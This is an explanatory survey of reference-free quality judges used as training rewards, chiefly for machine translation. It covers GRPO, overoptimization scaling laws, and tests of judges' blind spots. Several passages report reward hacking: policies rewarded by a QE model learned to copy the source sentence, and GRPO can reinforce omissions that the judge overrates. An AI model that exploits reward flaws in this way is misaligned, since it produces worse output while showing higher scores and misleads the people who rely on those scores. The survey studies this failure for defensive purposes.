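# Blind Spots of Reference-Free Judges Used as Training Signals

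## What is a reference-free judge, and how does it train a model?

A reference-free judge is a model that scores a piece of text, such as a translation or an answer to a question, without a correct version to compare it with. Machine translation researchers call such judges quality estimators, or QE models, and use them to flag bad translations when no good one is available. Large language models now score translations this way too, along with essays, advice and other text that has no single right answer.

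Many developers now use the judge's score for training as well as measurement. The score becomes the reward, the number that training pushes a model to raise. The model being trained is called the policy. A judge has a blind spot when it fails to lower the score for some kind of error. A blind spot makes measurements somewhat wrong, but when the score is the reward, the policy may also learn to make the error more often, because the error doesn't lower the reward and sometimes raises it.

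### Scoring with and without a reference

Let x be the input (in translation, the source sentence), y the output, and r a reference, which is a correct translation or answer, usually written by a person. A reference-based judge computes f(x, y, r), and a reference-free judge computes f(x, y). Other judges compare y with r and ignore x. *xCOMET* (2023), which introduced a translation judge of that name, lists all three input types and notes that the source-only type is called either "quality estimation" (QE) or "reference-free evaluation". *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines QE as a function of a source sentence and a candidate translation that needs no reference at scoring time.

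### How developers build a quality estimator

A quality estimator learns from human ratings, which come in two main forms. In direct assessment (DA), a rater gives the whole translation one number, typically between 0 and 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and assign it a category and severity, and the score is a weighted count of the errors. MQM is more expensive than DA but provides more detailed information.

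CometKiwi (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) is a typical QE model. It joins the translation and the source into one sequence and passes it through a multilingual encoder, a network that turns text in many languages into lists of numbers. A learned weighted average merges the encoder's layers, and a small two-layer network maps the list at the first position, which represents the whole pair, to a score f(x, y). Training adjusts the weights to reduce ½(h − f(x, y))², where h is the human rating. Some versions also learn to tag each translated word as OK or BAD.

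CometKiwi was first trained on 657,000 rated translations in 24 language pairs, each with its reference, and only the later fine-tuning used the source and translation alone. "Reference-free" therefore means that the judge scores without a reference, even though references were used in its training. The ratings came from yearly competitions at WMT, the main machine translation conference, so the squared error averages over the mistakes that competing systems made in those years.

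MetricX, Google's family of judges, is trained in a similar way but uses larger models. *MetricX-24* (2024) describes fine-tuning first on DA ratings and then on MQM ratings. Using only MQM data in the second stage seemed to make the model partly forget the languages it had learned in the first, and adding a small share of DA data mostly restored them. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) applies this two-stage method to Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model. The second stage uses equal parts DA and MQM ratings, and a label in the input indicates the type of rating.

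Among the judges that recur in this field, COMET-QE and CometKiwi score from the source and translation only. UniTE, MetricX-24 and xCOMET are hybrids that can score with or without a reference. The accuracy a hybrid loses without a reference can look negligible. In the WMT24 results that *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) reproduces, MetricX-24 scores 0.721 for overall agreement with human ratings with a reference and 0.714 without one. That is a good reason to trust the judge for comparing ordinary translation systems, but it is little evidence of how the judge handles errors that those systems seldom make.

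### Language models as graders

A general language model can grade answers without special training. A developer writes a prompt that contains the question and the answer and asks for a score. Some developers add a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question, and the grader marks each one as met or not met. A rubric is not a reference, but one that lists the facts a good answer must contain gives the grader some of the information a reference would.

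*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) presents TransRubric, a judge for translation. A language model checks a translation against a quality rubric, lists each problem with its type and severity, and gives a score from 0 to 100, with or without a reference. On data from the WMT26 competition, TransRubric without references reached 0.832 on a combined measure of agreement with human raters, while CometKiwi reached 0.575, the lowest figure in the comparison.

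The rubric explains little of that gap, since a competition entry with the same underlying model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 0.830. The strength of the underlying model seems to matter most. A reference-free grader built on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.697, below the 0.746 of chrF, a simple measure that counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference.

### Why such judges serve as rewards

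A reference-based reward needs a reference for every training sentence. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, wanted to improve translation for languages that have plenty of ordinary text but few or no human translations to learn from. They built their reward on MetricX without references, because a reward of the form f(x, y) needs only the ordinary text. But the data for training judges is also scarce. Ibrahim and colleagues tested QE models on 41,412 translation directions and point out that human quality ratings exist for far fewer, so a judge has often been trained least on the languages where developers most need it.

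Outside translation, the difficulty is that no answer key exists. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but a short story has no such answer, so work such as *Writing-Zero* (2025) looks for rewards that would extend reinforcement learning to writing.

Training on such rewards often works. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained the translation model NLLB-200 using only source sentences. The reward was the average of the CometKiwi score and a measure of cross-lingual similarity. Translation into all 13 languages improved, with the largest gain, 5.03 chrF++ points, in Traditional Chinese. Since chrF++ compares outputs with human references and was not part of the reward, that gain is hard to attribute to the model exploiting flaws in the judge.

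Large developers also train models with reference-free judges. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) lists five rewards for Google's open translation models, including MetricX-24, run with an empty reference, and a fine-tuned language model that marks MQM errors without a reference. Only chrF uses references, and these are Gemini 2.5 Flash translations that MetricX picked from 128 samples per source text, also without references, so even this reward depends on MetricX's reference-free scores. In human evaluation, the largest model beat its starting point in most of ten language pairs but got clearly worse in Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. That comparison tests the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show the effect of the rewards alone.

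Results were more mixed for Cohere's translation model. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report a reinforcement learning step that used a language-model judge as the reward. The step made translations more faithful to the source but harmed a few languages with little training data, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. Average quality went from 80.1% to 80.0%, and then training on preferred and rejected translations raised it to 81.8%.

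### From choosing outputs to reinforcement learning

Developers can lean on a judge lightly or heavily. Optimization pressure is a loose name for how hard a procedure searches for high scores.

The lightest use of a judge is to choose among finished outputs. The policy produces a set of candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest f(x, y). In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 candidates per sentence. They also used COMET-QE to filter training data and as a reward. Choosing among outputs doesn't change the policy, so a blind spot in the judge can only do harm by selecting bad outputs that the policy already produces.

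In best-of-n fine-tuning, the developer samples n outputs for each input, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and trains the policy on it as though a person had written it. Liu and colleagues trained a comparison model this way with n = 32. Google's selection from 128 samples is similar, except that one model wrote the samples and another learned from them. Because this training changes the policy's weights, the judge's choices still affect the policy's outputs after the judge is removed.

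Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that repeats the selection again and again. For one input, the policy samples a group of n outputs, and the judge gives them rewards R₁ to Rₙ. Each output then receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Then the changed policy samples new groups. Liu and colleagues used groups of eight. Most versions also limit the size of each update and add a penalty for drifting far from the original policy.

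The formula scores each output only relative to the others in its group, so an output gains by beating them whether the group is excellent or dreadful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general account of these methods, points out that when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages large.

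GRPO usually optimizes hardest against the judge because each round starts from the model updated in the previous one. An output that was rare at the start can become common and keep scoring well. This ranking reflects typical use, though, and best-of-n also optimizes hard when n is very large.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which studied reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores a prompt and an answer, so it is a reference-free judge. Because human labels cost too much, Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a "gold" model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller judges on the labels,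 optimized a policy against a small judge, and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

The gold score rose and then fell, both under best-of-n selection and under reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they began. Two simple curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

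Here α governs the early gain and β the later loss, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). More comparison data gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.5 for n = 32 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest search tested. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n before reaching the same gain or the same damage, so divergence cannot be used to compare optimization pressure between methods.

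Training a judge on more data lets it withstand more optimization, but only slightly more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization adds no gain and risks harm. Ten times as much data raises that limit by only about 2.3. The law closely fits experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. The theory behind it describes a judge that runs out of information about which outputs are good, which is a different problem from a judge that consistently scores one kind of bad output too high.

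The difference helps explain why quality falls at all. Gao and colleagues consider a judge whose score is true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, picking high-scoring outputs still raises true quality on average, but by less than it raises the score. This kind of noise therefore can't explain a fall in quality. An error that the judge scores above a correct output would be enough to cause one.

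### Tolerated and preferred errors

A tolerated error scores about as well as a correct output, while a preferred error scores higher. The two affect training differently, as an invented example shows. The policy has sampled four English translations of the German sentence "Die Klinik in Graz nahm am Montag 14 Patienten auf, zwei blieben über Nacht".

| Output | Judge's score | Advantage among all four | Advantage among the first three |
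|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic in Graz admitted 14 patients on Monday; two stayed overnight. (correct) | 0.84 | +0.37 | −0.71 |
| The clinic in Graz admitted 41 patients on Monday; two stayed overnight. (wrong number) | 0.84 | +0.37 | −0.71 |
| The clinic in Graz admitted 14 patients on Monday. (omission) | 0.90 | +0.94 | +1.41 |
| Clinic Graz took Monday 14 patient up, two night. (garbled) | 0.62 | −1.69 | n/a |

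The wrong number is a tolerated error. Training reinforces it exactly as much as the correct translation, so the reward does nothing to remove it. A system that picks the highest-scoring candidate would have to choose between the two at random. The omission, a translation that leaves out part of the source, is a preferred error in this example. Selection by score always returns it, and GRPO reinforces it more than twice as strongly as the correct translation.

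Early on, this may do little visible harm. GRPO mostly penalizes the garbled output, the correct translation also becomes more likely, and average quality rises. But training soon makes garbled outputs rare, and the last column shows the advantages for a group without one. The correct translation now scores below the group's average, so GRPO makes it less likely. This is a small example of overoptimization, and it happens even though the judge's scores have not changed.

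The judge's preference need not be strong, either. If the omission had scored 0.846 instead of 0.90, the last column would be the same, because the formula divides by the spread of the group. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues add a small constant (0.0001) to the denominator to avoid magnifying trivial differences when the scores converge, but it has almost no effect on a gap of 0.006. In an extreme case from real training, Liu and colleagues found that models rewarded by a QE model alone came to repeat the source sentence in some language directions. How far a preferred error spreads also depends on how often the policy already makes it, since GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples.

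## What does a judge lose without a reference?

A reference gives a judge one correct answer. In translation, the reference is also in the same language as the output, which makes the two easy to compare. A reference-free judge has to work out from the input alone what a correct output would contain. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) makes the best-known case that this is a basic handicap.

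### The judge as a generation model

A translation model gives a score θ(x, y) to every possible output y for an input x, and a search procedure looks for the output with the highest score. A reference-free judge f(x, y) has the same form. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the judge amounts to a generation model, even if nobody built it to generate anything. Its own best output is

y* = the y that maximizes f(x, y)

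A developer can search directly for y*, the translation the judge scores highest, because the search needs no reference. Even a better translation cannot score above y*. Deutsch and colleagues also expect the judge to favor systems whose outputs resemble y*.

They tested this on three judges. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, so an ordinary search with that model finds outputs close to y*. For COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings, they took candidates from a strong translation system and kept the highest-scoring one. QuestEval scores summaries by generating questions from the document and the summary and checking whether each text answers the questions generated from the other. They built summaries for it one sentence at a time, always adding the sentence that raised the score most.

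The search beat all the competing systems in every dataset by the judge's own scores. For German to English, the best COMET-QE score among the WMT19 entries was 0.347, and picking from the candidate list raised it to 0.478. Reference-based metrics often rated the optimized outputs as average or worse. One Prism-src output mistranslated a man's bad hangover as a powerful cat, because the German word *Kater* can mean either. Prism-src gave it a better score (−0.4) than the correct human translation (−1.6).

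Prism-src also scored the human references below all but one of the German-to-English systems. COMET-QE had less of this bias, perhaps because its training data included some ratings of human translations.

To test for favoritism, Deutsch and colleagues used each judge's optimized outputs as stand-in references and measured how closely each system's translations matched them. The resulting system scores correlated at 0.95 with Prism-src's scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE's.

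### What follows from the argument

The formal step is correct, but it doesn't show that lacking a reference makes a judge wrong. Any function of x and y has a highest-scoring output, and if f were the judgment of a perfect bilingual expert, y* would be the best translation. The harm comes from outputs that f overrates, which a search for high scores tends to find.

When a system translates new text, it has no reference, so only a judge of the form f(x, y) can score its candidates directly. In training, each source sentence can come with a fixed reference r, and a policy can learn to raise f(x, y, r) just as it can learn to raise f(x, y). The reference does change which translations score highly. A reference-based judge normally gives a near-perfect score to an exact match with r, so at least one of its peaks is a correct translation. Nothing guarantees that a reference-free judge has a peak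 at any correct translation.

The high correlations are weaker evidence of favoritism than they look. If y* is a decent translation, similarity to y* roughly measures quality, so any judge that tracks quality will correlate with it. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high when their outputs resembled its own. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if that study didn't find it distorting the rankings. No human rated their optimized outputs, so the evidence that quality lagged behind the score comes from other metrics.

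Favoritism in a judge is hard to establish. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a judge that prompts GPT-4.1 mini to mark errors without references. In Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, the judge ranked human-corrected machine translations first and translations that people had written from scratch 15th. It may be rewarding polish or favoring text that stays close to the source's structure, as machine output tends to.

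The low rank could also be partly deserved. A year earlier, human raters ranked the professional Czech-to-German reference only 9th to 12th among 21 entries (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

The prediction about direct optimization has held up better. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favor systems that choose among candidate translations using quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the candidate that agrees best with the others under some metric. That metric is often reference-based, with the other candidates serving as references, so the problem isn't unique to reference-free judges.

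Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free judges only for diagnosis, not for measuring progress. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) offers a partial way around the judge's bias in measurement. It combines a judge's scores for many outputs with human ratings for a few, and uses the human ratings to correct the judge's average error. This makes the comparison between two systems unbiased, however biased the judge is. When outputs without human ratings are plentiful, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and the human ones. Ordinary training on a reward has no such correction, because it acts on each score as it stands.

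### Judging from half of the input

A reference-free judge of translation can check meaning only against the source, but it can score well without making that comparison. *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality* (Sun, Guzmán and Specia, 2020) examined the datasets behind the quality estimators that had dominated WMT 2019. The ratings were skewed toward good scores, and models could do well on them while reading only the source or only the translation, because difficult sentences tend to be translated poorly and clumsy translations are often inaccurate. Sun and colleagues concluded that the models captured fluency and difficulty but not adequacy, which is whether the translation preserves the source's meaning.

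Those models are now outdated, but the WMT25 organizers ran a similar check on recent ones. They included a judge called sentinel-cand, which receives only the translation. They measured how often each judge ranked two translations of the same source in the same order as human raters, with an allowance for ties. Sentinel-cand scored 0.494. CometKiwi, which also receives the source, scored 0.484, and GPT-4.1, prompted for a score without a reference, scored 0.489.

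The source-only version of MetricX-25 reached 0.524, and GEMBA-v2, which averages repeated scores from GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.533. Both beat a judge that never reads the source by only three or four points.

Such a small margin means that a good overall score is weak evidence that a judge would catch a fluent mistranslation. It doesn't prove that these judges ignore the source. If most of the differences between competing translations are visible in the output, a fluency judge will do well on them, and one that also checks meaning has little room to score higher.

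Some competing systems may have trained against judges like CometKiwi, but that can't explain why CometKiwi trailed. When the organizers kept only systems that had probably not done so, CometKiwi's agreement with human rankings of whole systems rose from 0.526 to 0.551, while Sentinel-cand's rose more, from 0.572 to 0.684.

### Why the source is a weak check

One cause is that the rated translations come from real systems and contain few gross errors, so these errors add little to the squared error that training reduces. If a share ε of the training examples contain a gross error and the judge scores them too high by Δ, this adds about ½εΔ² to the average loss. With invented but plausible values of ε = 0.001 and Δ = 0.5, on a scoring scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.000125. Random disagreement among raters, with a standard deviation of 0.1, adds 0.005, forty times as much. Training therefore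 does little to correct a judge that misses the rare gross errors, even though they are severe.

Another cause is the encoder. COMET-QE predicts its score from a multilingual encoder's outputs for the source and the translation, e(x) and e(y). Such encoders produce similar outputs for sentences with similar meanings, even across languages, so a small distance between e(x) and e(y) is a useful sign that the translation preserved the meaning. But if the policy copies the source, then e(y) = e(x) and the distance is zero, so no real translation can be closer to the source.

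The layers above the encoder could learn to penalize an exact match with the source, but only from rated examples of copying, which are rare. A judge of the form f(x, y) also has no input for the requested language, whereas a reference is already in that language. The argument applies less exactly to CometKiwi, which processes both texts as one sequence. This explanation is based on the models' design rather than a direct measurement, but it is consistent with the source-copying that Liu and colleagues saw in training.

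In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (August 2026), Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal measure how much the source matters when a reference is also present. They took 6,902 examples in 14 translation directions from ACES, a test set of correct and flawed translations. They kept the correct translation fixed and replaced either its source or its reference with one from an unrelated example.

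COMET, a reference-based judge, gave the original examples an average score of 0.882. Replacing the source with text unrelated to the translation lowered the score by only 0.042, while replacing the reference lowered it by 0.435. The reference had the larger effect in 99.5% of the examples.

Newer judges used the source much more. xCOMET-XXL's score dropped by 0.41 for the source and 0.61 for the reference. MetricX-24 counts errors, so higher scores are worse, and its score rose by 9.2 points for the source and 12.4 for the reference. For translations out of English, its two effects were about equal.

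The COMET test is only indirect evidence that a judge without a reference is left with the weaker of its two inputs. COMET was trained with references, and comparing two texts in one language is easier than comparing across languages, so it could do well in training without learning the harder comparison. A model trained without references has to rely on the source. The test also kept the matching reference when it replaced the source, so COMET still had good evidence that the translation was sound.

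Even if a newer judge's score changes a lot when the source is replaced with an unrelated one, the judge may still fail to detect a single missing clause. Replacing the source for CometKiwi itself would be a more direct test, but it wouldn't show whether CometKiwi detects smaller errors.

### Questions that the grader cannot answer

A language model used as a grader can be told which language to expect and can reason about the question. But without a reference, it needs to know the answer, or at least recognize it. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters.

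Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with full answers. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 maths and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, after correcting its answers. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three experts marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Any answer with a mistake counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict.

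Five of the six models then served as graders, each judging one answer at a time. Experts had also marked the graders' own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's κ, which measures agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Grader | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: expert reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: expert reference |
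|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions that a grader could not answer, its verdicts without a reference were not much better than chance. Agreement recovered once the grader had the expert's answer, so most of the problem was missing knowledge rather than those questions being harder to grade.

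When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers to a question it had got wrong, agreement fell from 0.30 without a reference to 0.16 when it first wrote its own.

A reference helps because it is correct, whether a model or an expert wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement across the graders was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer, and 0.69 with the expert's answer. A small model with an expert reference could grade better than GPT-4o without one.

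These results matter for training because the grader is often the same model as the policy, or a closely related one. The questions where the reward is least informative are then largely the ones the policy gets wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also found that graders accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models, and that the gap was especially large without a correct reference.

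The graders in this study are now old. Current models can answer many more questions, so a grader should less often face one it can't answer. But developers also tend to train on questions near the limit of what their models can do.

### References have blind spots too

Gain and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their experiment. They argue that adequacy means faithfulness to the source, so the source should be the main standard and a reference only supporting evidence. A reference is just one person's answer, and COMET halved the score of a correct translation because the reference was wrong.

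Even a good reference can mislead a judge. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could belong to either man. If the reference specifies whose it is, a judge may penalize a translation that keeps the ambiguity. Gain and colleagues want quality estimation to become the primary measure of adequacy, though they accept that a judge given the source can still rely on fluency.

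Wrong references are common enough to matter. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 MT-Bench reference answers written by GPT-4 and found that 15 were incorrect or had faulty reasoning. When they gave graders deliberately altered references, the graders' agreement with the experts was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference.

The WMT25 results show a milder version of the same problem. In three language pairs, human raters ranked the professional reference below many machine translations. chrF's agreement with the human ranking of systems was 0.152 lower in those pairs than in pairs with excellent references. For COMET-22, the reference-based counterpart of CometKiwi, agreement was 0.043 lower, while several reference-free language models agreed with the raters more. The two groups of pairs contain different languages, so reference quality may not explain the whole difference.

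A correct reference doesn't guarantee correct grading either. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a person graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and language models did the same when given the correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the person on 69% of answers by a strict count and 84% by a looser one. Policies have also learned to exploit graders that are given reference answers.

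References did not help judges detect some of the worst translations at WMT25, where several systems had written in the wrong language, dialect or script. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each judge could identify translations that a human had rated below 10 out of 100. They measured this with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. For English to Bhojpuri, a second human scored 78%, CometKiwi, which uses no reference, scored 58%, and COMET-22, which uses one, scored 30%. For English to Serbian, MetricX-25 scored 51% both with and without a reference.

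### How large the gap is now

The cleanest comparison is between a judge that uses references and a closely related one that does not. WMT25 tested three such pairs of judges on 14 language pairs. MetricX-25 and TASER, a prompt for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, each have a version with references and a version without. The third pair is COMET-22 and CometKiwi, which are separate models with similar training data. "Same source" is how accurately a judge orders translations of one source text, and "systems" is how well it agrees with human rankings of whole systems.

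| Judge | Same source: no reference | Same source: reference | Systems: no reference | Systems: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi / COMET-22 | 0.484 | 0.539 | 0.526 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.524 | 0.539 | 0.681 | 0.727 |
| TASER | 0.499 | 0.549 | 0.833 | 0.846 |

For ranking systems, a strong language model has nearly closed the gap between judging with and without references. GPT-4.1 reached 0.849 without references, the highest figure of any judge. But GRPO compares outputs for the same input, so the "same source" columns are closer to what a training reward needs. There, TASER still lost five points without a reference, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.489, well below the 0.554 of chrF, a much simpler metric. The organizers were surprised that such simple metrics did so well and could not fully explain it, though the unusually long and difficult texts may have contributed.

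The size of the gap also depends on which systems produced the translations. Among systems that had probably not been trained against metrics, MetricX-25's gap in ranking systems almost disappeared, with scores of 0.747 without references and 0.749 with them. One possible explanation is that references help most when a system has learned to get high scores from the judge. But the gap between CometKiwi and COMET-22 grew from 0.183 to 0.219 on the same reduced set, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

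WMT26 added new languages and changed how human ratings were collected, so its scores are hard to compare with the previous year's. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Garland and Berger (2026), whose *Pterodactyl* is another reference-free entry, could report agreement with the official human ratings, because these were not yet out. TransRubric's lead over chrF on WMT26 data confirms that a strong reference-free judge can beat a simple metric that has a reference, but it doesn't show how much the same judge would gain from a reference.

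## Which translation errors do quality estimators miss?

A judge's overall agreement with human raters is a poor measure of how it handles errors that are rare in the test data, and the ratings often don't identify the type of error. Lavie and colleagues explain that in 14 of the 16 language pairs at WMT25, raters highlighted errors and gave an overall score but did not say what type each error was. Researchers therefore look for blind spots by building translations that each contain one known error and examining how judges score them.

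### Two ways to test a judge

A perturbation test damages a good translation in one controlled way and measures how far the score falls. If t is the good translation of x and t′ is the damaged one, the drop is

D = f(x, t) − f(x, t′)

A large D means the judge penalizes the error, a D near zero means it gives little or no penalty, and a negative D means it rewards the error.

In *Pushing the Right Buttons*, Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021) built such a test from machine translations into English that human raters had scored highly. One sentence, translated from Russian, reports that a man named Blackwood "had not intended to offend Buddhism". MonoTransQuest, one of the strongest quality estimators of the time, gave it 0.83. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning, but the altered sentence still scored 0.82, so D = 0.01.

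A drop of 0.01 is small compared with the drops that edits can cause even when they leave the meaning intact. Kanojia and colleagues also tested such edits. In a sentence translated from Romanian, replacing the punctuation marks with random ones lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.69, twelve times the drop from losing "not" in the Blackwood sentence. In training, the candidate translations of a sentence differ in wording and punctuation as well as in accuracy. Those differences can easily outweigh a penalty of 0.01, so in practice training barely discourages an error with a tiny D.

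Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, ran a larger test, with about 31,000 examples and 35 kinds of change to English translations from ten languages. Different judges use different scales, so they divided each drop by the drop for an empty translation:

z = [f(x, t) − f(x, t′)] / [f(x, t) − f(x, empty)]

An error that lowers the score as much as an empty translation would has z = 1. If an empty translation of the Blackwood sentence scored 0.23 (an invented figure), deleting "not" would give z = 0.01/0.60, or about 0.02.

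A ranking test records only which of two translations scores higher. In one DEMETR pair, the correct translation dates the Chinese consulate in Houston to 1979 and the flawed one dates it to 1997. A judge passes if it scores the 1979 version higher by any margin, and fails if the two tie. Over many pairs, a pass rate near 100% means that the judge penalizes the error. A rate around 50% indicates that it tolerates the error, and a rate far below 50% indicates that it favors the error.

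A 2021 version of COMET-QE showed both failures. Its pass rate was about 50% when the flawed version was a translation of an unrelated sentence. When the flawed version lacked only its final punctuation mark, COMET-QE scored it above the complete sentence in 88% of pairs.

The broadest ranking test is ACES, which Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou first released in 2022. According to Gain and colleagues, it covers 68 kinds of accuracy error in 146 language pairs, and a later study ran 47 judges on it. Some of its items have an ambiguous or incomplete reference, so only the source shows which translation is right. The later study found that judges given a reference often failed to use the source and were misled by surface similarity to the reference.

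### What DEMETR found

The table gives pass rates from DEMETR by error severity. PRISM-QE is another name for Prism-src, the judge that uses a translation model's probabilities.

| Judge | Uses a reference | Critical errors | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | No | 84.5% | 76.7% | 89.9% |
| PRISM-QE | No | 96.7% | 95.7% | 99.2% |
| COMET | Yes | 96.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |

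COMET-QE was more sensitive to minor errors than to serious ones. Its sensitivity z was 0.46 when a word appeared twice in a row and 0.72 when it appeared four times, but only 0.16 for either a replaced name or a negated sentence. Readers ignore a repeated word but may act on a wrong name, so a training reward should penalize the wrong name more.

PRISM-QE passes nearly all of these tests without a reference, but partly because of how the tests were built. The undamaged sentences came from Google Translate, and PRISM-QE tends to score machine output highly, even above human translations. Almost any change to a likely sentence makes it less likely, which lowers its score. PRISM-QE would probably do worse if the correct translation were an unusual but accurate human one.

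Other choices in these tests also affect the results. A random edit often spoils the grammar as well as the meaning, so a judge that only measures fluency can pass. DEMETR contains only sentences of 15 to 25 words, translated into English and taken mostly from news and reference material. DEMETR and the test by Kanojia and colleagues cover only judges from 2022 or earlier. The best evidence on current judges comes from the WMT25 challenge sets, which outside teams write to expose weaknesses, and from newer studies of single errors.

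### Omissions

A translation can read well even when it omits part of the source, so a judge can detect the omission only by checking that each part of the source has a counterpart in the translation. In their GPT-4.1 mini prompt for WMT26, Kim and colleagues ask for omissions to be marked in the source, because the translation contains no wrong words to mark.

Kanojia and colleagues made 20 versions of each sentence, each missing one random content word, and averaged their MonoTransQuest scores. In one example, "At a hearing in December" became "At a hearing in", and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.82. Across the test set, the drop for a missing word was hard to tell apart from the drop for edits that preserve the meaning. MonoTransQuest therefore largely failed to penalize omissions, even ones that left the sentence obviously ungrammatical.

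DEMETR tests omissions more cleanly. One of its sentences says that rangers "closely monitor" the participants in a pest control trial, and the damaged version drops "closely" but still reads as a correct sentence. Other DEMETR omissions remove a subject or a main verb, which a judge could penalize for the grammar alone. COMET-QE did worst on the groups of errors that include the smaller omissions, but those groups also include wrong tenses and overly general words, so the low pass rate isn't clear evidence about omissions.

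The most extreme omission is an empty output. For WMT25, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, paired 40 Japanese texts, ranging from single punctuation marks to full passages, with empty Chinese translations. Human raters would normally give an empty translation the lowest possible score. The judges varied:

- MetricX-25, which the study counts among the judges that use references, gave scores around the middle of the range it gave to real competition entries.
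- mr7.2.1, a prompt for the language model Gemma 3 27B, gave most of the empty outputs very low scores but put some of those for longer passages in the top half of its range.
- UvA-MT, which scores a translation by its probability under Gemma 3 12B, gave every empty output the same very low score.

Empty outputs pose little danger in training because a developer can filter them out with one line of code. The result matters more as a warning about partial omissions. If a judge gives an empty translation a middling score, there is little reason to trust it to penalize a missing clause correctly. Still, an empty string is an unusual input for a neural network, and a judge could mishandle it while scoring ordinary omissions sensibly.

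The evidence suggests that the older judges tolerate omissions, but none of these tests shows that judges prefer them. A mild preference for shorter translations, covered below under length, could lead judges to score a translation higher for omitting content.

### Additions and hallucinations

Translators usually call extra content an addition and reserve "hallucination" for text with no basis in the source. Kim and colleagues' prompt makes this distinction and instructs the model to treat every hallucination as a major error. For testing judges, it is more useful to classify these errors by how much of the output is unsupported by the source. The whole output may be about something else, it may begin correctly and then depart from the source, or it may be a correct sentence with one invented detail.

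COMET-QE scored at chance when DEMETR replaced the translation with an unrelated one, even though this error should be the easiest to detect because nothing in the output matches the source. COMET-QE did penalize shuffled words, which suggests that it was mostly measuring fluency.

This failure is not typical of reference-free judges. PRISM-QE averaged 97.4% on tests of three gross errors: an empty output, an unrelated translation and shuffled words. If the three counted equally, it passed at least 92% of the tests with an unrelated translation, since its scores on the other two could not exceed 100%. The newer judges xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 also reacted strongly when Gain and colleagues gave them an unrelated source.

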